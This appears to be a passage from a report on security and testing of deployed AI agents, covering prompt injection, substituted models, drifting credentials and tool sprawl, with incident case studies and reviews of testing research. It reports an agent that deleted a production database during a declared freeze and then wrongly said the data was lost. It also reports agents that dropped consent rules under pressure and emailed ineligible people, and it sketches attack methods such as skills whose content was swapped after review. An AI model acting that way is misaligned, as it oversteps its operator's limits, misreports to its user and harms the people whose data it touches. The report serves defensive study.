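On 29 October 2026, the attacker used another stolen credential to reach Cursor's customers directly. The attacker placed altered copies of the editor extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the cache that supplies downloads for Cursor's extension marketplace. The copies were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users requested the affected versions.

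Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, reports that the altered extension sent details about the computer to the attacker and tried to set up remote access. On most machines the remote access failed because the extension lacked administrator rights. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) covers the disclosure by outside researchers at OpenSourceMalware, who had seen no further malware after the first. One of the researchers warned that anyone with automatic updates on could have received the altered version.

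Cursor removed the extension, shut the marketplace down and rebuilt it, and Anthropic released a new version. Affected users had to do more than uninstall the extension, because it left other programs running on their machines.

The attacker changed the extension file but kept the name. The publisher was honest, and Open VSX, the public registry behind Cursor's marketplace, never held a malicious copy. A developer who had reviewed the extension a day earlier, or checked the registry copy that afternoon, would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the downloaded file's checksum with one from the publisher could have revealed the change. The malicious part was ordinary program code, so the attack did not require a model to misread anything.

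A skill can turn malicious without any change to its own file, because it may direct the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how a security company demonstrated this in June 2026. The company built a harmless-looking skill, got it into popular marketplaces and advertised it. The marketplaces' scanners examined text that was harmless at the time, and after the skill had passed every check, the company replaced the content at the address. Hoppe checked parts of the story against public records on GitHub and notes that the company sells security products.

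Attackers have since used a simpler version, editing the skill itself. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, reports that attackers cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. Researchers at the security company Zenity found dozens of dangerous variants, and one family had 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims is probably much lower, partly because some people may have downloaded a skill before the attackers added the code.

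In October 2026, attackers also targeted the connection between agents and their models. The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) describes code packages, distributed under the name of a fake start-up programme, that stole data and redirected AI agents' requests to services the attackers ran. This put the agents in the same position as agents behind a dishonest relay. The incident appears to be the closest public case to model substitution by an attacker, although it was reported as malware.

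### A coding agent with access to production data

The best-known accident with a coding agent happened in July 2025 and involved no attacker. Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's agent, which creates software from a user's description. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

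Lemkin discovered the loss while working with the agent and posted screenshots of the exchange. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but a rollback recovered it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly apologised and called the deletion unacceptable. He announced separate development and production databases, easier restoration from backups and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the case as an example of a provider separating the two databases only after an agent had deleted production data. The public record consists mostly of Lemkin's posts and Masad's reply, so it remains unclear why the agent ran the command.

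Before the freeze, Lemkin was building the application, and the agent had some reason to write to a database. Afterwards it had none, but its access stayed the same. This is the kind of credential drift that happens when a task shrinks, although here the gap between access and need opened at once rather than over months. Lemkin had no simple way to withdraw the permission, so he gave the agent an instruction instead, which the model could fail to follow.

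### Where two risks met

| Incident | Risks involved | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Prompt injection, combined with the user's full access | Demonstrated only |
| Replit's deleted database, 2025 | Surplus access, a form of credential drift | Confirmed, then reversed by a rollback |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Standing tokens; credential drift at some customers, perhaps | Confirmed data theft, with more than 700 organisations exposed |
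| Skill with replaced content, June 2026 | Prompt injection through a tool that changed after review | Demonstrated only |
| Fireworks AI and three customers, October 2026 | Standing credentials, and old secrets in stored agent traces | Confirmed data theft |
| Altered Claude Code extension, October 2026 | A stolen credential and a tool that changed after adoption | Confirmed distribution to at most 5,000 users, with no later payload seen |
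| Packages that redirected agents' requests, October 2026 | A malicious tool, with model substitution possible | Confirmed malware; no confirmed substitution |
| Alibaba Cloud's error messages, December 2026 | Prompt injection through a trusted tool | Confirmed injection, with no known disclosure |

EchoLeak's injection let an outsider influence one answer, and the potential harm depended on what the user had permission to access. The same email would have put far less data at risk if sent to a new employee with three shared folders than if sent to the finance director. In the Cursor case, old credentials led to a malicious tool, which could have collected new credentials from users' machines.

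These incidents are closer to cases of a tool changing after someone had reviewed it than to tool sprawl in the strict sense, which did not clearly cause any of them. An operator with many tools is more likely to encounter such a change, but the altered extension could have harmed a developer who had installed nothing else.

The large confirmed thefts in the table all began with a stolen or exposed credential. The prompt injection cases were either demonstrations or had no known loss. Attackers may prefer credentials because a valid token works reliably, while a model may ignore an injection. Thefts by injection may also happen but go unnoticed. The eight cases were chosen for their documentation, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

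### Rates, unreported cases and quiet changes

Some companies give percentages in their incident notices. Cursor reports that the breach exposed agent traces for fewer than 0.05% of users and API credentials for less than 0.01% of customers. These figures measure how far one incident spread within one company, not how often companies like Cursor have such incidents.

The public record also favours some kinds of incident over others. For a case to become public, somebody has to notice it, trace it to its cause and disclose it. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that 100 credential thefts and 100 harmful model substitutions happen in a year, with the following chances at each stage:

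credential theft: 80% × 70% × 50% = 28%

model substitution: 10% × 20% × 10% = 0.2%

The public would hear of about 28 thefts and probably no model substitutions, although both were equally common. It is realistic for the final factor to be higher for thefts, because laws in many countries require companies to report a theft of personal data, whereas hardly any company has to announce that a cheaper model handled its refund requests badly for a week.

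*Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises an experiment by Dragos, an industrial security company, that gives some idea of what goes unreported. Between July and November, researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web addresses and decoy credentials that alerted the researchers when anyone used them. Third parties opened the addresses and used decoy credentials for Amazon's cloud service. Dragos reported evidence that providers had been compromised and that companies in inference marketplaces had looked at customers' prompts without authorisation. Real credentials usually don't send such alerts, so their owners might never have connected a later theft with an AI service.

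Unannounced model changes are even harder to find in case reports, because they can happen without a break-in, a missing file or a stolen record. The wrongly rerouted Codex requests of February 2026 came to light as a complaint about service. If a substitute model at a shop sent a few more parcels to old addresses, the support team would probably blame bad luck or careless customers.

Even a thorough post-mortem may not show whether a new safeguard would have prevented the incident. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented run of four tool calls. A second model scores the calls for risk at 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the operator is considering a rule that stops the agent at any score above 0.94. The rule would have stopped the agent at the third call, in time to prevent harm from the fourth call but not from the second. If the log records only that harm occurred during the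 run, the operator cannot tell whether the rule would have prevented it.

This kind of analysis also assumes that everything else about the agent stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the model behind a fixed name changes without notice, the logged steps no longer represent the running system. Someone at the shop who reruns a failed ticket a month later might get a correct answer from a newer model and close the case as a one-off.

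## What tests before release cover and what they leave out

Before release, a team tests an agent with one model, one set of tools and one set of credentials, all of which can change later. The claim that internal testing seldom covers the four risks is hard to check because companies keep most of their tests private. The public evidence comes from system cards, the test files of open-source projects and surveys of development teams. It shows that the largest laboratories test extensively for prompt injection and that most other developers publish little about their tests. The evidence on tests for the other three risks is mostly indirect.

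### What developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

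The other developers mostly left readers to rely on whatever the maker of the underlying model had published. Staufer argues in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that companies often concentrate on the safety of the underlying model and disclose little or nothing about the agents they build on it. A model's system card describes tests with tools and instructions that the model's developer chose. The shop's agent has different tools, so the card gives only a rough idea of how the agent will behave.

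Developers may have run tests that they didn't publish. HubSpot, for example, had outsiders attack its Breeze agents in a penetration test but published neither the method nor the results. That test might have examined credentials and tools thoroughly. Staufer and colleagues gave every developer four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

Published testing for prompt injection has improved since then. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released attack success rates for newer models, including some for complete browser agents. But none of these companies can test the shop's particular combination of tickets, tools and accounts.

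### What open-source projects test

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026. Conventional software tests, such as checks that a function returns the right value, appeared in 137 projects (87.3%). Security or safety tests appeared in 95 (60.5%), but only 8 (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks.

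Some of the security tests nearly cover credential drift and tool sprawl. The Browser Use project tests whether its agent stays off prohibited websites, and Google's Gemini CLI tests whether its agent recovers when it has too few permissions. Tests like these check whether a limit works, but not whether it still suits the task. If someone adds 40 websites to the permitted list, a test with a prohibited website will still pass.

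In 144 of the projects in the same review, plug-ins or MCP servers could extend the agent's abilities. Dai and colleagues found an explicit register or configuration of these extensions in 105 of those projects and none in the other 39. Without such a list, an operator can't compare the tools connected today with the approved ones.

These counts cover only what a repository contains. A company may run further tests on its own servers, and the presence of a test file doesn't show that the test catches anything. The sample also has a large share of coding and browser agents, so it may not represent support agents well.

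The 60.5% figure overstates how common security testing is, because a project needs only one test to count. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites another study of open-source agents, in which only about 7–8% of individual tests concerned security, performance, resilience or similar requirements.

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly ten large open-source agent projects test their harnesses. It focused on code that depends on the model's output, such as the part that reads a tool call and runs the tool. On average, the projects' tests ran 44% of the lines in this code, with results ranging from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code.

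A test can run a line of code without detecting a fault in it, so Xiong and colleagues also put small artificial faults into the code and counted how many made a test fail. On average, 34% did. Checks on which tools the agent may use generally had better coverage than code that coordinates several agents, probably because it is easier to define which tools are permitted than what good coordination is.

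Better test coverage would make these harnesses safer, but it wouldn't deal with the four runtime risks by itself. Even if tests covered every line of the shop's program, the program would still send a substitute model's bad decision to the right tool in the right format.

### How companies evaluate their agents

*AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 companies that sell AI products. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their products, 19 relied on developers to test as a side task, and 17 had little confidence that model updates improved the product at all. A company that can't tell whether an announced update helps will probably also have trouble noticing if its model is replaced without notice and the product gets worse.

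*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that in 75% of its case studies, teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions of the agent. Many teams also kept a set of questions with known good answers and added to it as experts reviewed real conversations.

Users can spot wrong answers, but they usually can't tell when an agent has accessed more than it needed. A customer who gets a correct tracking number has no way of knowing that the agent took it from an export containing thousands of other people's addresses. Likewise, in most of the unsafe *AgentS4D* runs, the agent still gave the user the document they had asked for.

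The claim that internal testing seldom covers these risks is well supported for prompt injection in open-source projects, but wrong for prompt injection at the largest laboratories. It is plausible for the other three risks, but none of these surveys reports how many teams test their agent on a substitute model, check whether its credentials still suit the task, or repeat their tests after connecting new tools.

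### Tests that hold the configuration still

Part of the gap comes from good testing practice, which holds the model, the tools and the data fixed. If all three changed between two runs, nobody could tell which change caused a failure. *SoK* (2026) proposes security benchmarks that fix the model, its sampling settings, the agent's configuration and the tools for each run. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends pinned tools and frozen data for regression tests, which repeat old cases to check that nothing has broken.

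*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes tests that replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. At the shop, a mock could always return a call to look up a particular order, and the test could check that the program runs the lookup and handles the result correctly. The test is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it would pass whichever model the relay was using that day, because it never contacts one.

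Even a long series of successful runs with the real model leaves more uncertainty than it seems to. Suppose the shop runs 300 test tickets without a failure. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a company's agent completes 10,000 runs a day, a 1% failure rate means 100 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, perhaps zero, but 300 clean test runs can't rule out 100. To rule out more than one failure a day, the company would need about 30,000 clean test runs.

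The bound also applies only to the configuration tested. Suppose 10% of tickets later go to a model that nobody has tried. In the worst case, that model fails on all of them, and the bound on the overall rate becomes

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

or 1,090 failures a day. The substitute is unlikely to be that bad, but the original 300 runs contain no evidence about it. If the company had split those runs equally between the two models and seen no failures, the bound would have been about 2% for each.

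The calculation also holds only if real tickets resemble the test tickets. An attacker who adapts, like those in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, can write tickets that don't. A bound calculated from ordinary tickets therefore doesn't apply to a customer who keeps trying new attacks.

### One sentence of configuration

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) tested how much a small omission from an agent's instructions can matter. The agent's task was to send quarterly client updates for a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff. It had six simulated tools and a database of 415 invented contacts. Only 14 were eligible, because recipients had to be existing clients who were classified as professional investors and had agreed to direct marketing.

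One version of the agent's standing instructions included a sentence naming these three conditions. The other said only that the agent helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting. Voroshilov considers the vaguer version typical of small firms, where the compliance officer knows the rules but hasn't written them down.

A simulated manager then sent up to six messages complaining that too few people had received the update. None allowed the agent to ignore a condition or named a group to add. The messages came from the agent's own user, so they were ordinary workplace pressure rather than prompt injection.

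| Standing instructions | Runs with a search beyond the eligible group | Runs with messages to ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Conditions left out | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 4 and 13 would occur by chance about once in 400 experiments. (The paper's abstract compares 13 with 2, but the 2 comes from runs with only three messages from the manager.) In the largest run without the conditions, the agent wrote to 220 people, 131 of whom had no demonstrable consent on record. Under Hong Kong law, direct marketing without consent can be punished by up to three years in prison.

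A test's result also depends on what it counts. In all 30 runs, the agent searched at least once for people outside the eligible group. A test that examined only the emails sent would have found nothing wrong in 13 of those runs. The problem was who received the emails. Each one was well written and contained correct figures, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would have found nothing wrong in any run.

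According to the paper's subtitle, deployment practice, not model capability, determines compliance. The experiment hardly tests that comparison, because all the main runs used one DeepSeek model. Voroshilov also ran GPT-4o twice, without the conditions and with a lower step limit. In both runs, the model searched far beyond the eligible group, and in one it had reached 28 ineligible people when it hit the limit. Two runs can show that another model can fail the same way, but not that the choice of model matters less than the instructions.

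In *AgentS4D*, by contrast, changing the model had a larger effect than changing the harness. The two results are compatible because the researchers changed different things. A well-built harness can still lack a sentence specifying whom the agent may write to.

The experiment better supports a narrower argument, that a vendor's good test result may not carry over when a firm deploys the same model with a vague task description. Vendors normally state the task precisely in their evaluations, because otherwise nobody could score them. Voroshilov wrote the manager's messages, scored the runs alone and has a commercial interest in advice on AI governance, so a replication by someone else would help.

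### What simulated tools can hide

Voroshilov's account of building the test environment is useful in its own right. During the pilot, the simulated tools returned wrong results in four ways without reporting an error:

- A search in a format the tool didn't recognise returned no contacts, as if nobody matched.
- A misspelled field name had no effect, so a search meant to narrow the list returned the entire database.
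- Every request for a client's portfolio returned the same plausible figures.
- A wide search returned the 50 most compliant contacts first, so the agent never reached anyone it should have left alone.

The last fault made the agent look safe no matter what it tried to do. Voroshilov found it by looking for ways the environment might be protecting the agent, not through a failing test, and had to throw out 51 pilot runs because of faults like these.

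Invented data can also affect which failure a test finds. With the database of 14 eligible contacts, the agent tended to drop the investor classification and keep the consent rule. In another version, where missing consent was the main obstacle, it dropped the consent rule in all 15 runs. A company that tested with unusually tidy records could miss the failure its real records would cause.

Tests run with a test account also don't check the permissions of the account the agent uses in production. The shop's agent might pass with an account that can open 50 invented customer records, then use the old prototype account in production. The test couldn't have revealed the prototype account's surplus access, because the test account didn't have it.

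Testing with the production account would reveal more but would expose real customers to an unproven agent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes one compromise, shadow mode, in which the agent runs alongside the live system with read-only access. The shop could then see which records and tools the agent tries to use on real tickets. The shop would still have to protect the customer data the agent reads, and it wouldn't learn how the agent responds to the results of its own actions.

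Huo and colleagues say that a full test needs realistic inputs, a nearly complete copy of the production system and a way to check what changed in outside services. Development teams often have none of these while still writing the agent. Testing what happens when a tool times out or changes its format also requires a way to cause these faults on purpose, which current agent software rarely provides.

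### Capability and readiness for release

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, argues that teams confuse an agent's ability to do a task with its readiness for production. A capable agent may still have vague instructions, loosely defined tools or no named owner who can shut it down. The paper proposes a score from 0 to 100 for each of four areas: behaviour in tests (E), quality of the instructions and other context (Q), compliance (C) and governance (G). With equal weights, the overall score is the geometric mean:

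score = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

The score is a geometric mean, so one very low value pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. One finance agent in the study scored 2, 28, 55 and 50, which gives an ordinary average of about 34 but a geometric mean of about 20. Some problems, such as a critical safety failure, also cap the score below the level needed for release. Missing evidence counts as a reason to block the release, so a team can't gain by leaving its permission review blank.

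To test the idea, Bousetouane ran three models in two simulated fields, healthcare and finance. Each model worked once with a weak configuration and once with a fuller one that had clearer instructions, better-defined tools, stronger safeguards and more governance evidence. The agents went through 10,000 turns designed to provoke mistakes. The table shows the share of turns with a defect.

| Model | Weak configuration | Fuller configuration |
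|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.0% | 0.8% |
| All three | 65.7% | 17.8% |

For the two larger models, the configuration made a very large difference, while the choice between them made almost none. This fits Voroshilov's argument. But moving from the smallest model to the middle one cut the average defect rate by about 50 percentage points, slightly more than the 48-point reduction from the fuller configuration. The smallest model also failed on more than half the turns even with every improvement. Whether the model or the configuration matters more therefore depends on which models a company is choosing between.

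The fuller configuration changed many things at once, so the study can't show whether the instructions, the tools or the safeguards accounted for most of the effect. The defect rates are also a poor guide to everyday use, because the turns were designed to provoke mistakes.

The readiness score looks very accurate. Bousetouane calculated it for the 12 combinations of field, model and configuration, then put each through a separate test, which four passed and eight failed. Matching each passing combination with each failing one gives 32 pairs. The passing combination had the higher score in 31 pairs and tied in the other. Counting the tie as half gives an accuracy measure of 31.5/32, or 0.98.

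Every combination with the fuller configuration and one of the two larger models passed, and all the others failed, so a much simpler rule based on those two factors fits the data even better than the four-part score. Twelve cases with such a regular pattern can't show that the score adds anything. Bousetouane's company makes the testing software that calculates the score.

### Who controls each part

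A company that deploys an agent can test only what it controls or can observe. According to Staufer and colleagues, almost all the agents in their index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which most of the agents' vendors don't develop. Nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose among models from several providers. The vendor of such an agent doesn't know which model a customer will pick, and the customer can't inspect the model.

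HubSpot's Breeze is an example of divided control. HubSpot runs the platform and automatically selects an OpenAI model, while the customer decides what the agent is for and which events start it. Neither can test the whole deployment alone, because HubSpot doesn't know every customer's data and working practices, and the customer doesn't control which model is used.

Some of these limits are contractual rather than technical. If the shop uses Anthropic's API directly, it can name a fallback it has already tested, but if it goes through an undocumented relay, it may not know that a fallback exists.

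Responsibility can also be divided within one company. Iyer argues that a harmful action by an agent may involve the model, the person who wrote its instructions, the owner of a tool and the manager who approved the release, and that there is no usual rule for deciding who is responsible. At the shop, the identity team might issue the service account, the security team approve the courier's server and a developer test the replies. Each could work carefully without anyone testing what the agent can do with the account, the server and its replies combined.

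The evidence that this is a common cause of missing tests is thin. Iyer defines three kinds of team and works out which failures each would detect, contain and pass on to the right person, but didn't observe real teams. The main result depends on the assumption that teams building agents have no named owner for tool behaviour, chains of actions and the boundaries between teams, and Iyer acknowledges that the result disappears if this is false.

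Iyer matches the argument to public cases. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The case shows that a company may dispute responsibility for what its software tells a customer, but not how the airline's teams had divided the testing.

### Task success comes first

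Another, simpler reason teams neglect these risks is that they first need to know whether the agent works. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) collected research on evaluating agents and identified 103 benchmarks. Keyword searches of titles and abstracts linked 8 to authorisation, 11 to consequential actions and 3 to memory security. The counts are rough, since a benchmark may test permissions without mentioning them in its abstract, but the imbalance is large.

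Memory is a particularly unfortunate omission, because hostile text in stored memory was the most effective kind in the *AgentS4D* experiments.

Naik and colleagues also distinguish whether an agent can use a tool correctly from whether anything restricts which tools it may use and with what inputs. A benchmark can easily merge these two questions. An agent that completes every refund correctly would do well on the first and might still be able to refund any amount to anyone.

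Published results show a similar but smaller imbalance. In Staufer and colleagues' index, developers reported capability benchmarks for nine of the 30 agents and internal safety results for five. For most of the agents, they reported neither. Developers have a commercial reason to produce capability scores because customers can compare them when choosing a product, and they gain less from announcing that they removed unused permissions.

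### What a team could test anyway

Many of the missing tests require no new research. Huo and colleagues argue that teams should test both an agent's final answer and its trajectory, the recorded sequence of its reasoning, tool calls and results. They acknowledge that this is difficult because the same ticket can have many acceptable answers, the agent may handle it differently each time, and there is no accepted measure of how much testing is enough.

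The variety of acceptable replies makes an agent's writing hard to test, but it is much less of a problem when testing which records the agent opens. Two good replies to a customer may have few words in common, but looking up another customer's record is wrong whatever the reply says. A test can check the customer number in each lookup without judging the reply.

Huo and colleagues also provide a checklist for organisations. Its pre-deployment items cover recorded trajectories, a list of likely failures, acceptance criteria, a full test in a close copy of the production system, and procedures for human oversight and rollback. The checklist has no separate item for credentials, tool lists or the identity of the model, although a careful full test might uncover problems with any of them. Testing also cannot deliver the "risk-free" in the paper's title, as the bound from 300 clean runs shows.

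Xiong and colleagues provide the best evidence that more testing would help. They built a program that writes tests for agent harnesses, and it found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents they studied. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. The program still misses most bugs, since its tests detected only 43 of 250 past bugs from the projects, though the best existing method detected 2.

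For the shop, useful tests could be quite modest.

| Risk | Test before release | What the test can't include |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hostile text in tickets, customer records, tool results and memory | Attacks that nobody has written yet |
| Model substitution | The same tickets on every model the shop permits as a fallback | A model that a relay uses without notice |
| Credential drift | A comparison of what each production credential opens with what the task needs | Access that somebody grants later |
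| Tool sprawl | A comparison of the connected tools with the approved list | Tools that a server adds later |

A person could do the comparisons for credentials and tools with a spreadsheet, without a language model. Dai and colleagues add that each important route to a sensitive action should have a test that fails when its safeguard is missing. For example, a test should fail if somebody removes the rule that limits lookups to the ticket's author. They also recommend defining limits by what needs protection, so that the same rule covers a customer record whether the agent reaches it through the database or the returns export.

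Regression tests can also cover configuration changes. *SoK* suggests rerunning security benchmarks automatically and blocking a new version if its results worsen by more than a set amount, such as two percentage points. The shop could apply the same rule when it changes the model or connects a tool, even if its own code hasn't changed.

Cost is a reasonable objection to testing every combination. If the shop has two models, three sets of tools and two sets of credentials, it has 12 configurations. Testing each one 300 times would take 3,600 runs and cost $360 at an invented price of 10 cents a run. Most companies could afford that, but another two choices with three options each would raise the cost to $3,240, and people would have to examine the failures. The shop would do better to test the likely configurations thoroughly and forbid the others.

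Habit may explain why a team has no list of its tools, particularly where developers test as a side task. Cost can't explain it. The available surveys mostly record what teams do rather than why, but the high share of open-source projects with conventional tests suggests that developers know how to write tests and tend to write the kind they already know.

Some of the shop's problems existed on the day of release. The prototype account could already read and change every table. Someone with two lists would have found that in an afternoon, along with the pilot's translation tool if it was still connected. The courier had not yet built its tool, so no test that day could have found it.

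## Checks that continue after release

Suppose six months after the release, the courier updates its MCP server with a tool that redirects a parcel to another address. In the same week, a colleague gives the agent's service account access to the returns team's export so that the agent can answer questions about returns. Nobody edits the agent's code, so nothing prompts the shop to repeat its tests. To catch such changes, the shop has to keep comparing the agent with the version it approved. It also needs limits that hold before it catches a change.

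### A versioned list of what the agent can do

Dutta and Moharir propose an inventory for agents called AgentRiskBOM. It extends the software bill of materials, a list of components that companies use to find which of their programs contain a faulty library. Such a list may show that an agent includes a browser library, but not that the agent can email customers without approval. AgentRiskBOM therefore also records the model and its version, a checksum of the instructions, each tool's permissions and side effects, the scope of the credentials, how long memory lasts, which actions need a person's approval and what the agent logs. The operator keeps a copy for each version, and a program compares two copies and labels the differences, such as an added tool or a removed approval step.

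Dutta and Moharir wrote these lists for 13 open-source agents, then randomly changed each list up to three times, for 33 changes in total. The program found and correctly labelled all of them. Because every change was an edit to an entry that the program compares, the test confirms that the comparison works, but not that changes to a real agent would show up in the list.

Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate entries. If the shop filled in its list by hand at release, the courier's new tool would not be on it. The shop could instead have a program fetch each server's current tools and each credential's current permissions every night, which would reveal both changes by the next morning. A person would still have to write down what the task needs. The evaluation did not measure how much work it takes to keep a list current.

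AgentRiskBOM also gives each agent a risk score, which is less trustworthy than the comparison. When Dutta and Moharir scored the agents with a second formula, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, but the labels, such as "moderate" or "high", matched for only 46% of the agents. The score may help an operator decide which agent to review first, but it is a poor basis for passing or failing an agent.

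### Estimating the effect of a change from logs

Once the shop knows about a change, it has to find out what the change does. Zhao and colleagues designed AGENT-RISK to get as much of the answer as possible from logs the operator already has. Their main example is a new rule for blocking risky tool calls. The method goes through each logged run until the new rule would have acted differently from the old one. If that never happens, the log already contains the outcome. If the new rule would have stopped the agent, only harm before that point counts. If the agent would have carried on in some other way, the log has no record of what would have followed. The chance of harm under the new rule is therefore a sum:

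P(harm) = P(harm, run unchanged) + P(harm before a stop) + P(harm, run continues differently)

The log supplies the first two terms, as long as it records when any harm happened. Zhao and colleagues estimate the third by restoring a saved copy of the system from just before the point of difference and running the agent from there.

The method was tested on 7,200 logged runs of an agent that typed commands in an isolated test system. Harm meant running a command that broke a stated policy. The evaluation included two rules, one lenient and one strict, that refuse risky calls and let the agent try again.

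| Rule | Harm, from the log alone | Harm, with reruns | Harm in a live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Strict | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

Zhao and colleagues had decided in advance to approve a rule only if they could be confident that harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%. They could not decide on either rule from the log alone. With the reruns, they approved the strict rule and rejected the lenient one, which matched the live test results. If they had simply treated every refusal in the log as the end of the run, they would have approved the lenient rule by mistake.

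The reruns used 15% as many agent calls as the full live test. A smaller live test, just large enough to reach both decisions 90% of the time, would have needed about twice as many calls as the reruns. Neither comparison counts the 7,200 logged runs, which an operator with good logs would already have. Poor logs reduce the benefit. In another test, of a rule that stops the agent, the lowest limit on harm that the researchers could certify rose from 6.4% to 15.9% when the log did not record when harm occurred.

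The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't know about the new rule. When the researchers announced a rule in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up more often than predicted from the logs. The logs were even less useful for a new model, which did not repeat any of 99 logged runs, so every run would have had to start again. The tests used two open-weight models from one family, and the savings may differ for other agents.

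The same reasoning suggests that the shop should test the wider service account before the courier's tool. The wider account matters only for tickets in which the database refused a lookup that it would now allow. If that happened in 200 of last month's 10,000 tickets, the shop could rerun those 200 and keep the logged results for the rest. The courier's tool affects every ticket, because its description becomes part of every request. If the shop made both changes at once, it couldn't reuse any of the logged results.

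### Checking which model answered

Logging the model name in each response takes almost no effort and lets the shop count the fallbacks that a provider reports honestly, but it does not reveal a relay's hidden substitutions. The shop can look for those by repeating an audit at intervals. A series of audits can show when an endpoint changed, even though each one may miss a switch or raise a false alarm. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the questions, settings and scoring fixed and collecting fresh answers from the official API each time. Fresh answers matter because the official model's accuracy also varies. The official GPT-6 Astra answered between 95.2% and 99.2% of their questions correctly on different occasions, so a gap of four percentage points at a relay may not indicate a substitution.

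For each model, their comparison took 135 requests to the relay and 135 to the official API. At one cheap relay, the second round's 373 requests, which covered two models and included other checks, cost $1.20 in total. Paying people to grade the answers and investigate any gap costs more. Their investigation includes identifying the substitute model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* proposes a method for finding the candidate model, or mixture of models, that best explains the relay's answers. The shop could then run its own test tickets on that model.

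Both checks work without special help from the provider, but they cannot prove which model answered. Stronger evidence requires cooperation from someone on the provider's side.

#### Signed responses

A digital signature lets a recipient check who issued a message and whether anyone has altered it since. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model provider sign the parts of a response that an agent acts on, such as a tool's name and arguments. A small program beside the agent checks the signature before any tool runs. A relay may still make harmless changes to the response, such as to its spacing.

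In their tests, the check rejected every altered response and none of the 694 genuine ones. It added about 3 milliseconds to responses that typically took nearly 18 seconds. With only 694 genuine responses tested, the false rejection rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, the shop's 50,000 monthly requests would include about 200 failures a month.

The scheme does not sign ordinary prose. This would matter little to the shop, because the text of a reply to a customer is passed to the email tool as an argument. The greater obstacle is that model providers would have to adopt the scheme. Luo and colleagues ran the signing program themselves, in place of the provider.

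*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a scheme that signs the link between a request and its response. A signature on the response alone does not show that the relay asked for the right model, but if the signed request includes the model's name, a relay can't ask for a cheaper model without causing a mismatch. Guan notes that the signature does not prove which weights produced the answer or that nobody added a hidden prompt. A provider that diverts its own traffic could still produce a valid signature for the result. So far, the evidence for AEX is a prototype that Guan tested locally.

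#### Attested hardware

Attested hardware isolates a running program from the rest of the computer, including software that the machine's owner controls. It also signs a checksum of the program with a signature that can be traced to the hardware's manufacturer. A customer can compare this checksum with the expected one before sending any data. To identify a model, the checksum must cover the weights as well as the software, and someone the customer trusts must publish the correct value.

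Cai and colleagues measured how much confidential computing slowed a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor. Output fell by about 15% when the machine handled one request at a time and by 3% when it handled 64 at once. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of about 1–3% on newer processors with a well-configured system and 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in the result. They measured speed and assumed the security worked.

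The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that recent designs of attestation hardware trade some resistance to physical attack for speed. This is a weakness when a customer uses attestation to check on a host, because the machine may be in the host's own building.

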